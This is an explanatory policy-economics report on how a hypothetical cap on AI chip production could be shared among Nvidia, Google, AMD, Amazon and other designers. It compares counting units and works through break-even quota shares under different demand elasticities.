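# Dividing a cap on AI chip output among Nvidia, AMD, the cloud companies and new chip designers

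## Who designs AI chips and what a cap would limit

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Governments that wanted to slow the growth of AI could set an output cap, which is a limit on how many AI chips the world makes in a year. Someone would then have to divide that total among the companies that design the chips.

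No cap on AI chip output exists. If one did, how it was divided would matter to the designers about as much as its size. A company with a large share of a low cap might earn more than it does today, because scarce chips sell for higher prices, while a company with a small share might have no chip business left.

### How an accelerator comes to exist

The company whose name is on an AI chip rarely makes it. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip. A foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies, prints the main processor (the logic die) on silicon wafers. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the logic die and feeds it data. A packager then joins the parts. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes most of the logic dies and also joins them to the memory, using a process called CoWoS.

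TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate HBM, according to the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most AI chips come from TSMC's five-nanometre family of processes, which probably only two or three plants can run. A cap is practical only because inspectors would have so few factories to watch. China is the main complication. The Chinese designer Cambricon uses the Chinese foundry SMIC, so an agreement that covered only TSMC would miss Cambricon's chips.

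Nvidia and AMD are merchant designers, which sell their chips to other companies. Google and Amazon are in-house designers, which design chips, known as custom silicon, mainly for their own data centres. The big cloud companies both compete with Nvidia and buy from it. Google owned more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, attributes this to Google's in-house chips, called TPUs.

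Companies that design their own chips still buy a lot of outside help. Google sets the high-level architecture of the TPU. Broadcom, an American chip company, then does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data estimates that a TPU v7 costs Broadcom $4,600 to $5,500 to produce and that Google pays about $12,000 for it.

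Amazon keeps more of the work inside Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate data on chip components explains that outside firms, including Marvell and Alchip, support the development of Amazon's Trainium chips. These firms reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from Google's TPU. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company better known for phone processors, has also entered this business.

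These arrangements make it unclear whether a cap should give the right to make TPUs to Google or to Broadcom. Broadcom places the orders with TSMC, and it does so for several customers. In September 2026 its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic, and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, were all rising, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. If the right went to whoever places the order, Broadcom would control part of the chip supply of four AI companies. Epoch AI credits TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon. That seems the better convention for a cap too, because Google could in principle take its design to another partner, while Broadcom cannot make TPUs without Google.

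The distinction between merchant and in-house designers has also become less clear, because Google now sells its TPUs to other companies. It first delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to remarks to investors by its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, quoted by the technology investor Tunguz. The research firm SemiAnalysis had earlier put Anthropic's demand at a million TPUs or more. According to *AI: Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026), OpenAI now plans to buy TPUs and Oracle will rent them out. Most of the revenue from selling TPU systems will not arrive until 2027, so Google is still mainly an in-house designer, though that may soon change.

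Amazon owns its Trainium chips but rents most of them out. Epoch AI's rough guess is that Anthropic uses between 60 and 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips. Whether Amazon "uses its own chips" therefore depends on whether renting them to an AI company counts as use.

### The market as measured

Chips differ greatly in computing power, so Epoch AI converts them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for example, a million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. Measuring chips in another unit would change the companies' shares.

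Voronoi's *Ranked*, a data graphic that uses this measure, covers shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025:

| Designer | Type | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Merchant | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | In-house | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | Merchant | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | In-house | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | Merchant (China) | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Epoch AI's pages support the two smallest entries. It estimates Huawei's total for 2025 at 530,000 H100-equivalents, an average of 132,500 a quarter. It estimates Amazon's total for the second half of 2025 at 650,000 Trainium2 chips, or roughly 217,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. Nvidia's figure is consistent with Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which puts Nvidia's chips at over 60 percent of all existing AI computing power.

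The five shares are a little too high because they leave out other designers. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, though these are mostly weak. Microsoft has a chip called Maia, and startups such as Cerebras and SambaNova sell their own accelerators. Epoch AI thinks the designers missing from its data together account for less than 10 percent of the world's stock of AI computing power.

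A more serious weakness is that nearly all these numbers are estimates. The top of most of Epoch AI's ranges is about twice the bottom. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure, according to its *Changelog*. A regulator who had relied on the older count would have credited Amazon with almost 80 percent more chips than it had. An error of that size is tolerable in research, and Epoch AI corrected it openly, but a regulator handing out rights worth billions of dollars would need audited production records from the foundries and packagers.

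Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 800,000 chips, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That was twice the computing power of the quarter before. Google's share may not have risen, because the whole market is also growing fast. The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the table had grown at that pace, the total for the third quarter of 2026 would be about 9 million, and Google's share would be about 22 percent, the same as before. This calculation is rough and relies on a trend, but it gives no reason to think that the ranking has changed.

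Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about double the figure of a year earlier, according to Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang's return as CEO* (2026). Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that revenue. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent, meaning that about $75 of every $100 in sales remained after the direct cost of the goods. Nvidia earns this margin without a cap, and it would compare any quota with the profits it makes in an uncapped market.

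### What a cap would limit

An output cap is a binding limit on the total quantity of accelerators made in a period. "Binding" means that the industry would make more without the cap. A quota is the part of the cap that one holder may use.

The cap applies only to new chips, so it would not remove existing ones or restrict their use. Epoch AI estimates that the designers it covers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them that year. The cap would also leave most other types of chip unrestricted. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, phone processors come off some of the same production lines, but current accelerators are easy to distinguish by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits.

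How much a cap limits chip designers depends on how fast output would otherwise grow, as well as on the cap's level. Computing power sold per quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If governments froze output at today's rate, nobody would have to make fewer chips than now, but if that growth would otherwise have continued, after one year the industry would be making only 40 percent of what it would have made without the cap. Designers have persuaded investors to expect that growth and placed orders to match, so they would measure their loss against planned output. The loss would be largest for whichever designer expected to grow fastest.

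Higher prices would help offset this loss. When a cap holds output below what buyers would take at the old price, they bid the price up, and the extra profit per chip is the scarcity rent. Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce by Epoch AI's estimate, and Huang priced it at $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024. At $35,000, Nvidia makes $28,600 on each chip before its other expenses. If a cap drove the price up to $45,000 (an invented figure), the scarcity rent would be $10,000 a chip, or $10 billion on a million chips. The rent excludes the original $28,600, which Nvidia would earn without a cap. In this example, Nvidia would need the rent from nearly three chips to make up for each chip it could no longer sell.

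Chip designers might not keep the extra profit that a cap creates. TSMC and the HBM makers could raise their prices, or a government could sell the quotas instead of giving them away. A company that designs chips only for its own use would have none to sell at the higher price, but it would gain from having accelerators when its rivals were short of them.

### What has been proposed

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct proposal for a cap. It describes limits on chip production as one of several tools that would let governments halt very large training runs. Authorities would first define which chips count as high-performance. Countries or blocs, such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would then give production quotas to their domestic manufacturers under an international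 agreement. A chipmaker would need a licence to produce above a set threshold, and inspectors would compare its records of each batch of wafers with the factory's shipments.

Al Ramiah and colleagues use two existing systems as models. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on projected legitimate use, so that supply meets the need without leaving a surplus for misuse. OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, coordinates its members' oil output, which they restrict partly for their own economic reasons. A chip cap would start with the same aim as the drug quotas, but the scarcity rent could easily add some of OPEC's economic motive.

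The proposal assigns quotas to "domestic manufacturers", which could mean the factories that make the chips or the companies that design them. If it means the factories, Taiwan would hold most of the world's quota because TSMC is there. The United States would hold nearly all of it if the phrase means the designers, since Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon account for 97 percent of the shipments in the table above. The proposal's references to wafers and factory audits fit the first reading better. On that reading, TSMC's quota would have to be divided among the companies that order from it, and the section on production controls has no rule for doing so.

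The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, prefers to control how chips are used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement under which states would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. States would also track new chips as factories make them, and would allow groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities.

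The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It argue that production should continue under such a scheme because the chips bring large benefits and monitoring can contain the danger. The notes mention a ban on making new AI chips only as an alternative if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. Neither approach involves dividing output among designers, since monitored production needs no quotas and a ban allows no new chips.

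The problem of division arises when the world still makes accelerators, but fewer than buyers want. The production limits that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe would create this situation. A government that adopted them would have to decide how to divide the permitted total among Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and companies that have yet to ship a chip, and it would need enough of them to accept the decision.

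## How the unit counted changes each designer's share

In Voronoi's figures, Nvidia had 65 percent of AI chip shipments at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. Its share would have been about half if measured by number of chips, and above 85 percent if measured by sales revenue. The rules of a cap would have to specify a unit, and each designer would have reason to argue for the one that gave it the largest share.

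### Six counts of the same output

Regulators could count finished chips or H100-equivalents, or add up what buyers paid. They could instead count inputs: wafers of logic dies, wafers of CoWoS packaging, or HBM. Epoch AI's data cover all six units. For the inputs, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* calculates how much each designer used from the number of chips it made and the material each chip needed, then compares that with world supply.

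The number of wafers a chip needs depends on its size and on how often production fails. If 20 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer and 95 percent of them work, a designer needs one wafer for every 19 good chips. If the package were twice as large, the designer would need about twice as many wafers for the same number of good chips.

A chip count depends on whether "chip" means a processor die or the package that holds it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI reads this as 3 million packages, because each Blackwell package holds two dies and Huang was counting dies. The table below counts each package as one chip.

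The table gives each company's share of the total for the four largest American designers. The rows for chips, computing power and revenue cover January to September 2025, the months for which Epoch AI's January 2026 sales data are complete. The rows for materials cover all of 2025. This difference matters little for computing power, because adding Voronoi's fourth-quarter figures changes no designer's share by more than half a percentage point.

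| Unit | Nvidia | Google | AMD | Amazon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (packages) | 51% | 32% | 5% | 12% | Nvidia 41–62% |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 68% | 21% | 5% | 6% | Nvidia 58–77% |
| Logic wafers | 74% | 26% with AMD and Amazon | – | – | Nvidia 70–78% from rounding alone |
| CoWoS wafers | 67% | 14% | 10% | 8% | Google 17% on JP Morgan's figures |
| HBM (by value) | 77% | 9% | 8% | 7% | Nvidia 72% on TrendForce's figures |
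| Sales revenue | 86% | 7% | 4% | 2% | No interval stated |

The ranges for chips and computing power are the widest that Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals allow. The bottom of each range uses the low end of every Nvidia estimate and the high end of every Google and AMD estimate, and the top does the reverse. Amazon's count has no such interval, so the ranges use Epoch AI's suggested error of roughly 10 percent. The errors would rarely all fall in these directions at once, so the true uncertainty is smaller. Even at the top of its range, Nvidia's share of chips is well below its 86 percent share of revenue.

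Amazon's row uses Epoch AI's revised count of about 750,000 Trainium2 chips for the nine months. With the older count of 1.4 million, Amazon's share of all chips would have been 20 percent instead of 12.

Epoch AI checks its estimates of materials against those of outside analysts. JP Morgan estimates Broadcom's use of CoWoS in 2025 at 96,000 wafers, while Epoch AI estimates 81,000 for Google's TPUs. Part of the gap may come from chips Broadcom makes for other customers, such as Meta.

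The choice of unit matters most to Google, whose share is more than four times as large measured in chips as in revenue. Google and Amazon would get their largest shares if the cap counted chips, Nvidia if it counted revenue, and AMD if it counted CoWoS wafers.

### Why the shares differ

The chips Nvidia shipped in those nine months averaged 1.8 H100-equivalents of computing power each, compared with 0.9 for Google's and about 0.7 for Amazon's. Nvidia's average would have been higher without the H20, a chip it weakened to sell legally in China. H20s made up 16 percent of the chips Nvidia shipped but just over 1 percent of their computing power.

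The amount of memory on each chip explains much of Nvidia's large share of HBM. The B200 and its successor, the B300, have the same rated computing power in Epoch AI's data, but the B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM and the B300 has 288. The two chips would use the same quota if the cap counted computing power, but the B300 would use 50 percent more if it counted memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory also made up 63 percent of what the four designers spent on chip components in the last quarter of 2025, up from 52 percent at the start of 2024.

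The unit that gives a designer the larger share can change within a year. In 2024 Nvidia used 53 percent of the world's CoWoS and 46 percent of its HBM, so counting CoWoS would have given it a larger share than counting HBM. In 2025 it used 59 percent of the CoWoS and 69 percent of the HBM. Its newer chips had more memory, and US export controls had cut China's purchases.

The materials figures also include unsold chips, which used wafers and memory but do not appear in sales figures. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to Reuters, and it had written off another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s after the United States blocked their export in April. By comparison, Nvidia shipped 3.3 million chips between January and September. Epoch AI has no comparable stock figures for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their use of materials.

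AMD's share of CoWoS packaging is about twice its share of chips or computing power. AMD builds its accelerators from many pieces of silicon, which tends to use more packaging, and Epoch AI also estimates that AMD has a stock of unsold chips.

Revenue differs from the other units mainly because of Nvidia's profit margin. Nvidia's B200 and Google's TPU v7 have similar power, and Epoch AI estimates that they cost about $2,500 and $2,200 per H100-equivalent to make. But per H100-equivalent, Nvidia's customers pay about $14,600 for a B200, while Google pays Broadcom about $5,100 for a TPU v7. If regulators divided the cap according to revenue, Nvidia would get a larger quota because it charges more.

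For chips designed in-house, the table counts cost as revenue. Google sold no TPUs to outside customers in 2025, so the table uses what it paid Broadcom. For Amazon, it uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that a Trainium2 costs the company about $4,000. As Google sells more TPUs to other companies, Epoch AI plans to value them at the average price all customers pay. That could raise Google's share of revenue even if its chip output stays the same.

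### Where inspectors could count

Accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025 but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI. Its later method, which assumes a shorter delay between making a wafer and shipping the chip, gives 87 percent of CoWoS, 90 percent of HBM and 10 percent of logic wafers.

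The unit counted matters a great deal to an inspector, who would have to pick out accelerator wafers from a much larger total in the logic factories than on the packaging lines. TSMC's packaging lines handled roughly 640,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, and the four AI chip designers used about 560,000 of them. The logic factories produced some 3.8 million wafers, of which about 380,000 were for accelerators. Most of the rest went into other products. Apple alone probably uses more three-nanometre wafers than all four designers combined.

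HBM would also be easy to count at its three main makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, but buyers can store it. Over a third of the world's HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 did not go to the four designers, and Epoch AI links this to Chinese companies stockpiling before US export controls took effect that December. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks to China that month. Designers that expected a cap on HBM purchases would have the same reason to buy early.

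Counting at the packaging stage has a different weakness, because packaging could move away from TSMC. Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, reports an analyst's view that Google's growth could push it to use Intel's foundry. If regulators counted only TSMC's CoWoS wafers, any accelerators that Intel packaged for Google would fall outside Google's quota. Advanced logic production is harder to move, because TSMC does nearly all of it. Regulators may therefore do best to count chips at the packaging line and use logic wafer records to check for chips that never arrive there.

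About 13 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025 is not attributed to any designer. It may have gone to designers that Epoch AI does not track, it may have sat idle, or it may be an error in the estimates, and only TSMC could tell a regulator which.

### Server processors and chips without HBM

AMD also uses CoWoS for chips that are not accelerators. Its new server processor, called Venice, is a general-purpose chip that runs ordinary software and coordinates the accelerators around it. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives forecasts that Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, attributes to the investment bank Morgan Stanley:

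| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's CoWoS wafers | 130,000 | 530,000 |
| Of which for Venice | 50,000 | 270,000 |
| AMD's share of all CoWoS | 9% | 20% |
| Nvidia's share of all CoWoS | 53.4% | 45.6% |

AMD's Venice server processor accounts for half of the company's expected CoWoS use in 2027. Without it, AMD's share of the world's CoWoS wafers would be about 10 percent instead of 20. If regulators gave AMD a fifth of a CoWoS cap based on these figures, AMD could make fewer server processors and use the wafers for accelerators. It would then have about twice the quota it would have received for its accelerators alone.

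Leaving out Venice alone would be unfair to AMD, because Nvidia's Vera processor also uses CoWoS. iFeng's *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast of 5.75 million Vera chips and 6.75 million Venice chips in 2027. Regulators would have to exclude both, which they could do at the packaging line because TSMC knows which product it is packaging. But they would then be counting accelerators and measuring them in wafers. All of these figures are forecasts, though Morgan Stanley's 2025 total of 689,000 wafers is close to Epoch AI's.

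A cap on HBM or CoWoS would not limit some designs, however powerful they became. The startup Cerebras makes a single processor from almost a whole wafer and keeps its working memory on the same silicon, so it needs neither. Groq's first chips also used on-chip memory. Such designs are a small part of the market today. Groq told investors to expect $500 million in revenue for 2025, less than half a percent of what Nvidia's accelerators brought in. A tight cap could quickly increase these designs' share by making every other accelerator scarce.

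Startups and Nvidia, the largest designer, would both gain from this gap. Nvidia has since effectively acquired Groq, according to Epoch AI, so it already has access to a kind of accelerator that a memory or packaging count would miss.

### How designers would respond to the unit

When a quota limits one feature of a product, the maker can earn more by improving the features the quota does not limit. Economists have measured this effect in Japan's car exports to the United States, which Japan limited to 1.68 million a year from April 1981. Its trade ministry divided the total among the car makers. The limit applied to the number of cars, so a large, well-equipped sedan used as much of the quota as a cheap hatchback.

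Robert Feenstra's 1984 study *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980–81* estimated how much buyers paid for features such as size and power, to separate improvements in the cars from higher prices for the same car. About two-thirds of the rise in import prices after the limit came from better cars, and about one-third was a true price increase. This result fits the incentive closely, although the study covers only the start of the limits and Japanese makers might have moved towards more expensive models anyway.

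The same incentive would be strong for AI chips. Suppose a cap on the number of chips made a permit to produce one worth $10,000 (an invented figure). The permit would add 27 percent to the price of a $37,000 B200 but more than triple the cost of a TPU v6e, for which Google pays about $4,100. Designers would therefore use their permits on larger chips. Google could replace the v6e with the TPU v7 and get 2.5 times the computing power from the same number of permits, and Cerebras could use one permit for a chip the size of a dinner plate.

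Designers are already moving toward more powerful chips without a cap. When the computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, the number of chips rose by only about 65 percent because the newer chips are more powerful (You). A cap on the number of chips would speed up this shift, and so would do little to limit AI. In the car trade, upgrading gave buyers nicer cars without adding to the number of imports, but upgrading accelerators would add computing power, which is what governments would be trying to limit.

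A count of chips would also favour Google and Amazon for longer than a single year's table suggests, because their chips have more room to improve. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) puts Google's planned output in the same range as Nvidia's projected shipments. If the two companies' chips were similarly powerful by then, Google would have a large share of the computing power as well as of the chips.

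If the cap counted wafers, a designer would gain by getting more computing power from each one, through a better design, fewer defective chips or a more advanced manufacturing process. Differences in process would cause arguments, because Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 use a three-nanometre process, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips use an older one from the five-nanometre family. If every logic wafer counted the same, Google and AMD would get more computing power from each unit of quota until Nvidia caught up. Total computing power would keep growing under such a cap, though more slowly than without one.

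A cap on HBM would push designers towards chips with less memory, or with memory on the processor itself. If regulators counted stacks of memory, designers would order stacks that held more gigabytes. Under a revenue cap, Nvidia could charge less for its chips and more for the networking equipment it sells with them.

Computing power is the unit closest to what governments would want to limit, but capping it would remove most of the reward for efficiency. If Nvidia found a way to get twice the computing power from the same materials, it could sell about twice as much computing power under a wafer cap. Under a computing-power cap, it could sell no more than before and would gain only the saving in materials, about $3,200 for each B200's worth of computing power, which it sells for $37,000. Designers would still want to reduce electricity use, since buyers pay for that, but they would have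 much less reason to invest in faster chips. Some supporters of a cap would consider this an advantage.

Designers could also work around the rating. Nvidia did so under the US export rules of October 2022, which limited sales to China of chips that had both high computing power and fast links to other chips. Nvidia's H800 kept the H100's full computing power but had slower links. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 116,000 H800s before and shortly after the United States closed this loophole a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's rated computing power but more memory.

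Rated computing power is also an incomplete measure of what a chip can do. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its rated computing power grew 2.6 times, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Under a cap on rated computing power, designers could keep making AI systems faster on the same amount of computing power by improving memory, software and the links between chips.

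Computing power still seems the best unit, because a designer could not escape the cap just by making larger chips. Instead of measuring every chip, inspectors could count packages of each model as they leave the packaging line and multiply by a fixed rating for that model. This method would automatically exclude Venice and Vera. Chips such as Cerebras's would need a separate count at the logic factory. Regulators would have to set the ratings from their own tests, because a designer that supplied its own figures could gain quota by understating them.

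## What a share of the cap is worth to each designer

A cap would reduce a chip designer's sales but raise the price of the chips it could still make. The break-even share is the smallest share of the cap that leaves a designer no worse off than it would be without a cap. If all the designers' break-even shares add up to 100 percent or less, governments can divide the cap so that no designer is worse off. If they add up to more, any division leaves at least one designer worse off.

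In the example below, the break-even shares of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon add up to about 104 percent. Nvidia could give up some of its market share and still break even, while Google would need a much larger share than it has now. The total depends heavily on how much a shortage would raise chip prices, which nobody knows well.

### How to calculate the gain

A merchant designer such as Nvidia or AMD earns the price of a chip minus the cost of making it. Its gain from a cap is its profit with the cap minus its profit without one:

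gain = (new price − cost) × quota − (old price − cost) × old output

"Cost" here means the cost of producing one more chip. It excludes research and office expenses, which the designer would pay with or without a cap. These expenses are small compared with Nvidia's sales. In its latest quarter, Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion.

Setting the gain to zero gives the smallest quota the designer could accept without losing money:

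break-even quota = old output × (old price − cost) ÷ (new price − cost)

A company's break-even share is the quota that would earn it the same profit as before the cap, divided by the size of the cap. Suppose a company makes 10 chips at a cost of $10 each and sells them for $40 each, for a profit of $300. If a cap raises the price to $60, the company earns $50 a chip and needs a quota of six chips to earn the same $300.

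To earn the same profit as before, a merchant designer with a high profit margin has to keep more of its old output than one with a low margin. If the price rises by 43 percent, a designer with a 75 percent margin must keep 64 percent, and one with a 55 percent margin must keep 56 percent. The high-margin designer loses more profit on each sale it gives up, while the price rise adds the same amount to each sale either designer keeps.

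An in-house designer such as Google needs another term, because it also uses chips:

gain = (new price − cost) × quota − (old price − cost) × old output − loss as a user

The first two terms are the same as for a merchant. Each chip Google makes saves it from buying the same computing power at the market price, or lets it sell a chip at that price. Google's loss as a user is the higher price of the chips it still uses plus the value of the work it gives up by using fewer. Economists call this total a loss of consumer surplus.

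### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. One unit is a fixed amount of computing power, about that of one Nvidia B200. Prices are in thousands of dollars. Without a cap, the industry makes 100 units and sells them at 40 each. Governments then cap output at 70 units.

| Designer | Old output | Cost per unit | Units used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65 | 10 | – |
| Google | 22 | 15 | 25 |
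| AMD | 5 | 18 | – |
| Amazon | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Others | 3 | – | – |

The new price depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then:

new price = 40 × (100 ÷ 70)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

With an elasticity of 1, the price rises to 57.1. Nvidia's old profit was 30 × 65 = 1,950. It now earns 47.1 a unit, so to match that profit it needs 1,950 ÷ 47.1 = 41.4 units, or 59 percent of the cap. AMD's old profit was 22 × 5 = 110. It now earns 39.1 a unit, so it needs 2.8 units, or 4 percent of the cap, to match its old profit.

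Google's old output was worth 25 × 22 = 550 to it. As a user, Google cuts its use from 25 units to 17.5 when the price rises. It pays 17.1 more for each of those 17.5 units, or 300 in all, and loses another 57 on the 7.5 units it gives up. The total loss is 357, from the formula 25 × 40 × ln(57.1 ÷ 40). To leave Google no worse off, its quota has to be worth 550 + 357 = 907. At 42.1 a unit, that takes 21.5 units, or 31 percent of the cap.

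Amazon's old output was worth (40 − 15) × 5 = 125 to it, and it loses 171 as a user. To make up for both, it needs (125 + 171) ÷ 42.1 = 7.0 units, or 10 percent of the cap.

The four break-even shares add up to 104 percent, so no division satisfies all four companies, even if every other designer gets nothing. The result changes with the elasticity:

| Elasticity | New price | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | AMD | Sum |
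|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.6 | 39% | 30% | 12% | 2% | 83% |
| 1 | 57.1 | 59% | 31% | 10% | 4% | 104% |
| 1.5 | 50.7 | 68% | 31% | 9% | 5% | 113% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, governments could satisfy all four designers and have 17 percent of the cap left for others. Above an elasticity of about 0.87, the shares needed to satisfy the four would add up to more than the whole cap.

Nvidia's break-even share varies most, because Nvidia depends entirely on the price rise to make up for lost sales. Google's hardly varies, because a higher price raises both the value of its quota and the cost of the chips it uses, and in this example the two effects nearly cancel out.

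If governments gave each designer a share of the cap equal to its share of the old output, and the elasticity were 1, Nvidia would gain 195, or 10 percent of its old profit, and AMD would gain 27. Google would lose 258 and Amazon 149. At that elasticity, buyers spend the same total as before, so each merchant keeps its old revenue and saves the cost of the chips it no longer makes. Nvidia gains 195 because it makes 19.5 fewer units, which cost 10 each to make.

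Nvidia could not get this gain by cutting its output alone, because Google and AMD could make more chips and take the sales, which a cap would prevent. But with an elasticity of 1.5, the price would rise too little, and Nvidia would lose 96 at its historical share of 65 percent. With that share, it would break even at an elasticity of about 1.28.

Economists have studied a similar problem in emissions trading, where governments often give companies free permits to pollute. *Emissions Trading with Profit-Neutral Permit Allocations* (Hepburn, Quah and Ritz, 2012) calculates how many free permits would leave profits unchanged. It finds that giving every company permits for the same proportion of its past emissions would almost inevitably overcompensate some and undercompensate others. In the example, the merchants are likewise overcompensated and the cloud companies undercompensated.

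Hepburn and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, free permits covering less than half of an industry's past emissions would preserve its total profit. This estimate does not carry over to chips. They assumed that no company was large enough to influence the permit price, but Nvidia would be by far the largest holder of chip quotas. Their model also leaves out the losses companies suffer as users of their own product, and those losses cause the conflict in the example. Without them, the four break-even shares would add up to only 86 percent at an elasticity of 1.

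Google's break-even quota of 21.5 units is also more than the 17.5 it would use. It would have to sell the other four, whereas before the cap it bought three units more than it made. If Google kept all its chips, it would need an even larger quota to break even, because the extra chips would be worth less to it than the market price.

### Checking the costs and prices

A price of $40,000 and a cost of $10,000 give Nvidia a margin of 75 percent, almost exactly what it reports for the whole company. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia receives $33,000 to $42,000 for each GB200, the version of the B200 sold in large server systems, and $38,000 to $49,000 for each newer GB300. A price of $40,000 is within both ranges.

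The cost of 10 is higher than the $6,400 that Epoch AI estimates for a B200, which covers the chip module but not the rest of the server. Using 6.4 instead would raise Nvidia's break-even share from 59 to 61 percent. Higher memory prices could also close most of the gap. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes up $2,900 of Epoch AI's estimate (*NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*). *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* (Tunguz, 2026) cites a forecast that the price of HBM4, the next generation of this memory, will double. If the price of the B200's memory also doubled, the chip would cost $9,300.

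AMD's cost of 18 gives it a margin of 55 percent. Its company-wide margin was 54 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), a Chinese news report on its results. That figure includes processors for servers and personal computers, so the margin on accelerators alone could differ.

Google pays about $12,000 for a TPU v7, or about $13,000 for as much computing power as a B200. Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, which has only two-thirds of an H100's computing power, so matching a B200 would cost it about $15,000. The example's cost of 15 is close for Amazon and slightly high for Google. Lowering Google's cost to 13 leaves its break-even share at 31 percent.

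The numbers for use are less well supported. Google's 25 units are based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Google owns about 25 percent of the world's AI computing power. But that estimate covers all the chips Google has accumulated, and the example should use its share of new ones. Amazon's 12 units are a rougher assumption.

Amazon owns its Trainium chips but rents most of them to customers such as Anthropic, and it could pass a higher price on to those customers. If Amazon bore the loss on only four of its 12 units and its customers bore the rest, its break-even share would fall from 10 to 6 percent. The four break-even shares would then add up to almost exactly 100 percent.

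Google's loss might be smaller too. In a shortage, it could rent out some of its existing chips at higher prices. Its AI products would also face weaker competition if rivals had fewer chips. If these benefits offset half of Google's loss as a user, its break-even share would be about 25 percent.

### How demand responds to price

The elasticity matters more than any of these costs, and the evidence on it is poor. The closest published estimate is for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and AI companies charge for. It comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, where software developers buy access to many models.

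Good models cost more and attract more users, which can hide the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared companies that offered the same open-source model at different prices on the same day. They found an elasticity of 1.11, meaning that a company that charged 1 percent more sold about 1.1 percent fewer tokens. A simpler comparison that ignored differences in quality gave an elasticity of 0.55.

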